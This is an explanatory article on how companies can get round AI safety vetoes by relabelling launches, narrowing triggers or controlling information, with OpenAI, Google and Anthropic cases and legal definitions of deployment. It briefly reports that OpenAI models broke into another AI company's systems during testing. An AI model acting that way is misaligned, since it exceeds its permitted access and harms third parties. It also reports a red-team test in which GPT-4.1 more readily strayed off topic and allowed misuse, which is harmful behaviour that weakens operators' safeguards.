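# How AI safety vetoes can be circumvented without being formally overridden

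## What a safety veto is and how a company can get round it

A safety veto is the power to stop or delay the training, use or release of an AI model on safety grounds. A committee, a whole board or a single person may hold it. The best-known example is at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. In late 2025 the committee had four members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025).

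Developers create safety vetoes because the people who run a company have reasons to launch a model that have nothing to do with safety, such as revenue and the fear of falling behind a rival. A veto removes one decision from their control but leaves them most of the related ones. Management still names the product, picks the launch date, signs up the partners and oversees the test reports that the safety committee reads. With enough of those choices, a company can get a model into use without overruling the committee.

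### Override, change of plan and circumvention

In an override, someone with authority openly decides to go ahead despite a veto. Suppose a committee blocks a model and the full board then votes to release it anyway. Outsiders may think the board reckless, but they can see who voted for the release and know whom to hold responsible.

A company can also change its plans without getting round a veto. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had chosen not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Similarly, a committee's concern can shape a product without a vote if the company learns that the committee is uneasy about a model's hacking skills, blocks access to those skills, and puts the restricted product through whatever approval it still needs.

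A company circumvents a veto when it reaches the result the veto was meant to control without anyone using the veto, or without its use having any effect. From outside, this can look a lot like a change of plan, because in both cases the committee may never vote on the launch the company first had in mind. The test in most cases is whether the veto-holder would have had to rule on the step if the company had described it by its effects. For example, a company might open a new model to two million people outside the company and call this a research preview. If the committee would have had to approve a launch on that scale, the preview is circumvention.

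Motive is irrelevant to this test. A product manager who calls a release a "preview" gets round the committee whether they sincerely believe that a preview is not a launch or chose the word to avoid the committee.

The test assumes some agreement about what the veto covers. If the committee's remit is vague, even a perfect description of a step's effects won't settle whether the committee had to decide on it. The test also has to be extended to cases where the committee did vote. If the committee approved a model based on a report that left out the worst test result, its approval doesn't cover the step the company actually took. And if the company replaces the members who were going to refuse, the new committee does decide, perhaps with full information. The company then passes the test unless the test is also applied to the replacement itself, described by its effect, which was to remove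 the obstacle to a particular release.

### The five parts of a veto

Many of the ways round a veto start from its wording. A board might adopt a clause such as "No frontier model shall be released without the prior approval of the Committee." This clause can fail on each of the five things any veto depends on: which act needs approval, which companies are bound, when the veto-holder must decide, what information it receives, and its own membership and rules.

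The trigger depends on the words "frontier" and "released", and management can argue about the meaning of either. A compressed copy of an approved model may not count as a new frontier model, even if it turns out to be more capable than anyone expected. A release, in the plain sense, is any step that makes a model available to people outside the developer, whatever the launch is called. The clause does not include this definition, so a trial with selected customers may not trigger the veto. The clause also does not cover use inside the company. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections, and the sample clause would apply only to external deployment.

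A longer trigger does better. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risks. OpenAI's examples include:

- agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier
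- a decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it
- compressed models with unexpectedly large gains in capability

Words like "substantial" and "significant" still leave room for argument. The Framework assigns the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews risk reports, to interpret them.

The clause is in the passive voice and doesn't specify who releases the model. On a narrow reading, it binds only the company whose board adopted it, so a sister company or a partner with a licence to the model can launch as it likes. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the SSC's oversight extends to "controlled affiliates", which includes subsidiaries but not a partner that OpenAI doesn't control. The problems with the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up in 2021 to review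 models before release, arose between two separate companies.

The only rule on timing is the word "prior", which requires approval before release. Management could bring the model to the committee a year ahead, when there is little to test, or on the eve of a launch that it has already advertised. The committee also has no deadline for an answer. Read literally, the rule lets it block a release by never meeting, and executives can fairly complain about that. A time limit after which silence counts as consent could fix this, but then a committee that is slow, or still waiting for data, would approve the model by default. In the Framework, OpenAI dealt with the risk of a stalling SAG by letting leadership decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

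Approval means little if the committee does not know what it is approving, and the sample clause contains nothing about evidence. Even without lying, staff can test an early version of a model and ship a later one, or get approval for a chatbot and connect it to the web a month later. In both cases, the committee approved a different system from the one in use.

Whoever has the power of appointment decides who sits on the Committee. If they appoint members for short terms, a member who refuses too often may not be reappointed. If an ordinary board majority can amend the clause, the board can add an exception for previews one week and launch a preview the next. Doing this openly for a named model comes close to an override. If the board does it quietly, as a tidying of the rules, outsiders will have trouble noticing that the launch would otherwise have been subject to a veto.

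### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement runs from the SAG to the company's leadership to the SSC, and only the SSC holds anything like a veto.

Before releasing a model covered by the Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests for dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has crossed the "High" threshold, at which it would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, or the "Critical" threshold, at which it would open a new kind of route. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The SAG can also ask for deeper study before deciding. If a model crosses a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists how the harm could occur, how well the protections work against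 each route, and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different launch conditions.

The SAG can only make recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", which in the Framework means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all the final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Because the SAG has no veto, a launch against its advice would not be an override in the sense used here, and management has no need to circumvent it. OpenAI created the group as an "advisory body" in the earlier beta version of the Framework, so it did not lose a veto it once had.

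Under the Framework, the SSC can review decisions after leadership has made them. It also has visibility into the process and can require reports, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to "the Board". OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general, signed six months after the Framework, describe a stronger power.

### How the SSC got its powers

OpenAI's safety committee began as an advisory panel. The board formed it in May 2024 with four directors as leaders, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five of the company's technical heads as members (OpenAI, 2024). Its job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman was therefore helping to review a company he ran, and the committee could not have stopped him from releasing a model.

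According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC became an independent oversight committee of the board in September 2024. Kolter chaired it with three other members, and it no longer included Altman. Together with the full board, it now had authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for "major" releases, so management's view of what counted as major could affect which releases the committee heard about.

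The third stage came in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, attached conditions. Under the California agreement, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all of that board's meetings. The corporation and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The SSC can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported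 that the Delaware attorney general's statement likewise included the power to stop a new product.

If the committee does nothing, a release goes ahead under a power to delay but not under an approval right. A company therefore gains by withholding information from a committee that can only delay. Under an approval right, this helps only if the company can argue that no approval was necessary. The California agreement has language of both kinds. Which one governs an ordinary launch depends on the contract between the corporation and the nonprofit, and OpenAI has not published it.

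The agreements may not have enlarged the committee's powers much. Kolter told O'Brien that they largely confirmed the authority it already had, and the California text describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". They did add outside backing. California's attorney general receives the contract and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and disputes under the agreement go to a San Francisco court. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware also secured notice of significant governance changes and a promise that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, would have no seat on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, acknowledges that OpenAI filled the second of those places in September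 2026 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

Of the five parts, the body is now fairly well protected on paper, and the trigger is the least clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by legal advocates who had criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security" or released the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders know the veto is real, because Kolter has testified to two formal requests for delay, but they do not know which acts require the committee's approval. They therefore cannot apply the effects test with any confidence.

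In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its published Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, although the framework predated the company's restructuring and gave the SSC no right of approval. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after its models had broken into another AI company's systems during testing.

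In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, says "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient but doesn't name who made that judgment. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions the SAG or the SSC. The committee may well have approved the release, but readers can't tell from the two announcements.

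### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The bodies with comparable powers at OpenAI's two main rivals are closer to management. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three companies' mission statements, all of which promise to benefit humanity. But a mission statement doesn't give any particular body the power to veto a launch.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out who approves a release in their safety policies, which they revise often enough that the 2025 wording may no longer be in force. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They shared those decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors but had no vote on a launch. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required an internal governance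 body to approve the release of any model that crossed its danger thresholds. That gave the body a formal veto, but its members worked for the company that wanted to launch the model.

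## Three views of the problem

Some people who work on these arrangements do not think circumvention is a serious problem. Staff at OpenAI have argued for years that small, early releases make models safer, and on that view a limited preview is itself a precaution. A group of British parliamentarians regards such steps as loopholes that better rules could close, as does Not For Private Gain, which was written by lawyers. Two former OpenAI directors doubt that better rules would be enough. They had the power to dismiss the chief executive, which is stronger than a veto over any single model, and they lost their seats within days of using it.

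### Limited release as a precaution

OpenAI's argument starts from the limits of laboratory testing. In June 2020 the company began to let outside developers' software send requests to GPT-3, an early language model. It had prepared for misleading political content in particular. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by Miles Brundage and seven colleagues, reports that the company had stopped hundreds of users who were trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected. Some were producing spam for dubious medical products, and others wanted the model to act out racist fantasies.

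OpenAI had also misjudged one of its safeguards. It had limited the length of the model's answers because earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading texts. In a pilot study of longer answers, it found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The researchers came to think that short messages promoting misleading content could be the greater risk.

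OpenAI started with a small group of users and widened access as it learned. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and OpenAI ended the waiting list only when it was more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) made this a general policy. OpenAI would release new systems to a "steadily broadening group of people" and offer its best models through its own services, where it could watch for misuse and act on it. In the same post, the company defended delay, saying that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release and that some systems might need longer.

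OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the theory behind the policy. If AI that is generally as capable as people arrives in one sudden jump, a developer can only practise for that moment, by treating each earlier system with more caution than it seems to need. If it arrives gradually, each system resembles the next, and a developer learns how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one. OpenAI now expects the gradual course and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". For a model whose risks are unacceptable even given its benefits, the company lists intermediate steps, such as releasing it only to trusted users or in a restricted setting, or keeping it in-house and releasing tools that it developed.

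If this is right, a committee that can veto every outside test has to decide without some of the evidence it wants, because that evidence exists only after people outside the company have used the model. A committee that had to rule in advance on longer answers from GPT-3 would have had little to go on except the company's mistaken guess.

The case for management's discretion is partly about speed. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and uses automated tests to keep up. A committee of part-time directors could not sensibly vote on every change. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promises to confirm first that the danger has changed and to announce the adjustment. Critics may fairly see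 this as permission to race, but it's hard to write a fixed rule for a situation nobody can foresee.

A dispute over OpenAI's history suggests, however, that gradual release is compatible with a strong veto. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later. The company's 2025 post describes this as outsized caution by people who expected a sudden jump. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the caution made sense at the time and was entirely consistent with "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for learning through gradual release. If gradual release can include holding a model back, it can also include a committee with the power to do so at each stage. The argument for gradual release doesn't require that the people who want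 the launch also decide when to widen it.

OpenAI admitted in 2022 that treating an early model as unofficial can weaken precautions. The company at first viewed GPT-3 as an "internal research artifact rather than a production system", so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. This can happen even when nobody is trying to evade a rule.

### Rules that follow effects

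The parliamentarians objected to a description of this kind after Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public as an "experimental" release with no safety report. The activist group PauseAI published their letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on 29 August 2025. Sixty lawmakers had signed it when Nolan (2025) covered the story in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63.

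At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about who took part in the testing. The promises were voluntary and gave no one a veto. Like a veto, though, they depend on a trigger, in this case "deploying" a model. The signatories argue that a system has been deployed "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the company calls the release. They also worry that if Google treats standards it helped establish as optional, its competitors will have little reason to behave better.

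The letter makes three requests of Google DeepMind:

- define "deployment" so that it includes any model the public can use
- publish a timetable for future safety reports
- name the government agencies and outside testers that took part in testing each model, with dates

The proposed definition would settle the case before the signatories, but it would exclude private betas because they are not publicly accessible. GPT-3's first months outside OpenAI would therefore not have counted as deployment. Extending the definition to cover access by anyone outside the developer would close this gap, but it would also include the small pilot studies that OpenAI's researchers found useful.

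Not For Private Gain focuses more on structure than on labels. The project began with an open letter in April 2025, in which former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits and law firms asked two attorneys general to keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control (The Elysian describes the campaign). Its 2026 review notes that OpenAI now has two safety policies. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, and commits the company to stop developing a model further once it reaches the Critical threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, lacks that commitment and mostly covers models that outsiders can use. Yet OpenAI risks penalties under California law for breaking the newer framework, not the older one. The strongest promises therefore have weaker legal backing, and the project's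 lawyers doubt OpenAI's commitment to them.

OpenAI describes the arrangement differently. When it announced the newer document, OpenAI said that this document addresses specific legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Both descriptions fit the documents. The difference would matter if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, since there might be no penalty.

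The lawyers also object to rules that are written too late. The Preparedness Framework leaves the safeguards for Critical models to a future update, which OpenAI intended to make before any model reached that level. OpenAI then rated GPT-6 Astra Critical without having written the update, and Not For Private Gain criticizes protections improvised "at the moment of need". A committee in that position can still refuse a model, but it has no standard that management agreed to in advance.

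These critics mostly ask OpenAI for information rather than new wording. They want to know when and how the SSC has used its powers, whether those powers would survive a stock-market listing, and what money and staff the committee has. Staffing matters because the committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that anyone works for the nonprofit specifically to help them oversee the company.

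### When wording is not enough

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley think the weakness is more fundamental than staffing. Toner, who works at a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in 2018. In November 2023 they helped dismiss Sam Altman. More than 90% of the staff threatened to quit, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*, and Microsoft worked to restore him. Altman was back within days, and both women left the board.

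Six months later, in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded from this that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments must therefore build the rules. They regarded OpenAI as the best case for self-governance, because a nonprofit controlled the company and the directors had a mandate to uphold a mission of benefiting humanity, but they wrote that even there it "didn't work".

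Their testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, explains how a board can have formal power but struggle to use it. The jury watched video of both women's depositions in May 2026. McCauley said the nonprofit structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. She testified that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" in what management told them, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). In excerpts published in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026), she agreed that six incidents had led to the dismissal, three of which concerned safety reviews.

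Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board hearing little. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) quotes her conclusion that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

She also testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. This makes it hard to fix a veto through better drafting. A clause can require that a model be safe, but if no test settles the matter, the committee has to rely on the judgment of the people who know the model best, most of whom work for management.

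The old board also failed to add the expertise it wanted. Before the dismissal, it had considered several AI safety researchers as directors, including Paul Christiano. In the deposition that Heath excerpted, Toner said that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding one, and that he generally proposed people with commercial backgrounds. Christiano did join almost three years later, filling a seat that the attorneys general had required. Toner and McCauley think a company's own rules lack that kind of outside pressure.

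Both women want public law to supply that pressure. McCauley told the court that it was "very suboptimal" for such decisions to come down to one chief executive when the public good is at stake. In a TED talk in April 2024, Toner argued that the law should make AI companies disclose what they are building, what their systems can do and how they manage the risks. She also wanted outside auditors, so that the companies "aren't just grading their own homework", as OODA Loop quoted her, and incident reports like those that follow plane crashes. These measures could give a safety committee facts that management does not control, though no more formal power, and give a regulator grounds to ask why a model that the committee had refused was in use anyway.

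An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, similarly argues that serious self-regulation needs a body able to stand up to the chief executive, and that OpenAI's experience suggests "even that might not be enough".

Toner and McCauley lost the fight they describe, and others dispute their account. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the next board, replied in The Economist that they did not accept it, and pointed to an outside review they had commissioned. The jury in Musk's lawsuit found for OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the jurors were deciding Musk's claims against the company, so their verdict is weak evidence on whether the board could do its job.

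### Where they disagree

The need for public regulation no longer divides OpenAI from these critics. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules", and he asked Congress for mandatory requirements. His proposals include independent assessment and incident reporting, much as Toner's did two years earlier. They include no protection for a committee inside a company that refuses to approve a model. The remaining disagreements are narrower:

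- Is a limited release a release? For the parliamentarians, public access settles the matter. OpenAI's researchers see a small beta as a way of finding out whether a wider release would be safe. Neither answer deals well with a preview that is open to a million people but that the company can withdraw overnight.

- Who answers for a partner's launch? OpenAI's case for gradual release assumes that the model stays on its own services, where it can detect misuse and cut people off. It may lose that control if a partner runs the model, and the veto may not bind the partner either. A test based on who can use the model would catch the launch without settling which company had to stop it.

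- Do earlier commitments bend the decision? By the time a committee votes, management may have promised customers or investors a date. Toner and McCauley expect commercial pressure to win too often for anyone to rely on self-restraint. OpenAI can point to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which proves that a launch plan can give way, but one case is little guide to how often it will.

- What does the committee know? The board of 2023 did not trust what management told it. The SSC seems to press harder. Kolter testified that it had often asked for more data before a final review and that these requests had also delayed models, as Not For Private Gain notes. But a committee can only ask about tests it has heard of.

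- Does the committee survive using its power? Toner and McCauley did not. The SSC, on the other hand, had by Kolter's account met no pushback when it used its authority. The two cases differ in scale, because a delay gives staff and investors much less to fight over than the loss of a chief executive. An outright refusal to release a flagship model would be a harder test, and there is no public record of the SSC having made one.

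- Does drafting or disclosure work? A definition that follows effects leaves management less room to argue, but it may stop useful trials along with evasions, and somebody still has to enforce it. Disclosure avoids the drafting problem and depends instead on a regulator, a court or the public doing something with the information. Toner and McCauley would not trust a company to manage either one without a legal duty.

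## Does a "research preview" or "experimental" model count as a release?

Rules about AI launches tend to depend on a few terms that the company bound by the rule usually gets to interpret. A company can argue that a preview is not a "release" or "deployment", that its new product is not a "frontier model" because it has a stronger one in-house, or that a launch is not "major" or "significant". A promise that Google and other developers made at the White House in July 2023 used all three kinds of term. They would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", and the scope was models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

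A safety committee's power can depend on the same words. For example, OpenAI's management was to brief the SSC on "major" releases. Outsiders can rarely tell when a launch has avoided committee review because of its label, since companies don't publish their committees' agendas. But they can see whether a company has published a safety report it promised, so the best evidence on labels comes from missing reports.

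### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free without publishing anything about safety testing, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and Transformer noted that the announcement didn't contain the word "safety". Transformer argued that if the model was as good as Google said, it was clearly within the scope of the White House promise.

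On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not yet published a card because it considered the model an "experimental" release.

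The commitments Google signed in Seoul in 2024 let a developer withhold details that would increase risk, or that would expose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. The developer should still share those details with its home government. Google could have cited this exception, but its head of product relied on the word "experimental" instead. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote contain no exception for experimental models.

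On 16 April Google offered what PauseAI describes as essentially the same model under the name Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. This time it came with a model card, three weeks after the public first got access. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), the six-page card lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. The card also didn't mention outside testers until 28 April, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming any.

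Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, suggested two possible explanations for the delay. Google might have launched the model before finishing the safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all Google users had the model. Google's account is closer to the second. It said it would publish a fuller technical report "once per model family", when the family's final version became generally available. In the meantime, it was offering the "preview" widely to American college students.

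In August, 60 parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Google has consistently denied breaking its word. In April a spokesperson called the suggestion "inaccurate", and in August the company told Nolan that it was honouring its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

Google's denial is stronger on testing than on openness, both of which it had promised at Seoul. Google says it tested the model before launch, no outsider has shown otherwise, and even PauseAI accuses the company only of violating the "spirit" of that promise. But when reporters asked directly about the British institute in April, Google didn't answer, and its statement naming the institute came five months after the launch. A promise of openness has no obvious deadline, but that is a long delay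 given how quickly AI models are replaced.

There is no public evidence that Google also skipped an internal approval. But if one of its committees had held a veto over "releases", Google could have avoided the veto with the same explanation it gave reporters on 3 April.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

Two OpenAI launches in early 2025 show that the name of the launch and the description of the model can have quite different effects.

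In late February 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 as a "research preview", a label it had also given ChatGPT in 2022, and charged for access. In the *GPT-4.5 system card*, OpenAI called it the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and said it wanted to understand the model's strengths and limitations and to see uses it had not expected. Subscribers who paid $200 a month and developers on paid plans got access first, and cheaper subscriptions were to follow a week later, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025). Developers paid $75 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $150 for every million it produced, which were 30 and 15 times the prices Data Phoenix lists for GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI cited the expense as a reason for the preview label.

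OpenAI also seemed unsure what kind of model it had. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* pointed out that the first version of the system card said "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", but the version linked from the launch post left that sentence out. Either position is defensible, because GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's frontier by size but not by test scores. OpenAI had used more computing power and data on it than on any earlier release, but Fortune (2025) reported Altman's warning that it "won't crush benchmarks".

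Neither label exempted GPT-4.5 from safety review. OpenAI tested the model before launch and published a scorecard that rated it "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "low" for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI's rules at the time barred it from releasing any model rated above medium. A preview label does no harm if the rules apply the same way with or without it.

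OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a safety report because this too was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level that would block a release, and that without a report nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1's risks exceeded that level.

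CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about this, the company cited the scope of its new Preparedness Framework, which depends on a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold. It also cited a 2023 post in which it said it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", the phrase from the White House promise. The article also describes a test by SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. SplxAI set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

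That result shows that a model behind the frontier can behave worse than the one it replaces. It doesn't suggest that GPT-4.1 was dangerous in the Framework's sense, since straying from financial advice is far less serious than helping to kill thousands of people. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI had presented it as a kind of successor to GPT-4o.

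Defining the frontier by comparison creates a more general problem, because the line moves whenever anyone releases a better model. A company could release a series of models, each stronger than the last one it tested but weaker than its current flagship, and none of them would count as frontier. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether modified versions of older models need testing, but he said OpenAI should have been clearer that it had dropped an earlier commitment to test them.

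### Previews since then

Later previews have mostly come with documents. Google released Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" in November 2025, and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* called it the best model in the world for understanding several kinds of media. This time, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the most severe risks, are both dated the same month as the release.

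Google then used those results for a smaller model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says that "Gemini 3 Pro Preview" had reached none of the critical capability levels in the company's evaluation, and that Flash was less capable than Pro. This resembles OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1, except that Google put the comparison in writing and readers could look up the stronger model's results. OpenAI could have done the same, because it published a safety report on o3 and o4-mini in April 2025.

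In 2026, "preview" has often meant that fewer people get a model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with a phased release and a "Preview system card". In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some parts of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI still limited the launch, reasoning that no threshold covers every way people might use a model. The US government also restricted access to it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public but still published a system card, and The Decoder reports that the card includes detailed results on hacking.

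OpenAI also updated the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026, when it changed how people could access the model, to describe the safeguards for developers who connect their own software to it (OpenAI, 2026). A system card doesn't prove that a committee with a veto approved anything. But it's now harder for a company to claim that previews are too provisional to assess, since its rivals and often the company itself have assessed them.

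New laws may be part of the reason. Between the launches of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply and California enacted SB 53, which regulates the largest AI developers. Companies cannot rewrite the definitions in these laws.

### Three definitions compared

These texts determine when duties such as testing and reporting begin. None of them gives a committee a veto, but anyone who drafts one also has to define what counts as a release. The wording comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the copy of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the EU AI Act as interpreted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

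| | Preparedness Framework | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act that counts** | A new or updated "deployment" | Letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software | First supply on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, paid or free |
| **Models that count** | Any with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless an existing safeguards report covers the risks | General models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
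| **Main exception** | Compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in capability | Access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Research, development and prototyping before the model reaches the market |
| **Who settles doubts** | The Safety Advisory Group | The courts | The Commission, and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice |

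OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a frontier model released to the public even if the model is free and labelled experimental. Its first example of a covered deployment is "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. If OpenAI has assessed a model as a chatbot and then lets outsiders fine-tune it, publishes its weights or adds significant new features, the old reports may also no longer apply, in which case the launch needs a new assessment.

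The weak point is the phrase "plausible chance", because somebody has to judge whether a model might reach a threshold before running the tests that would show whether it does. GPT-4.1 is an example of this problem. In doubtful cases the SAG decides, and management appoints its members. The Framework's condition for publishing results is narrower than its condition for testing, since OpenAI promises publication only for "major deployments". An experimental launch could therefore go through every internal test without the public seeing a result.

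SB 53 deals better with the argument that a model is not at the frontier. Its test is the amount of computing used to train the model, including later fine-tuning, so a model can qualify even if the same company sells a better one. However, outsiders usually don't know how much computing a developer used. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must give annual advice on the law's definitions, and it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify which models qualify.

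A free public launch also fits the law's definition of "deploy", since a third party can be a single member of the public. The developer's best argument would be that the launch falls under the exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". OpenAI said it was previewing GPT-4.5 to understand the model's strengths and limitations, which is close to the purpose described in the exception, though the law didn't exist yet.

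The definition doesn't specify whose purpose matters. A student who uses a free model to write an essay is not evaluating it, even if the developer learns something from the logs. But evaluation must be the "primary" purpose, and a company that advertises a model to millions of people, or charges them for it, will struggle to show that it was. Fifty testers working through a set list of attacks would fall within the exception, as they should. An invitation-only trial in which 20,000 developers are already building products on the model is harder to classify.

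The developer also has some control over whether SB 53 applies again after the trial. It does if the company deploys a "substantially modified" version of the model, and the company describes in its own published framework how it decides that a modification is substantial.

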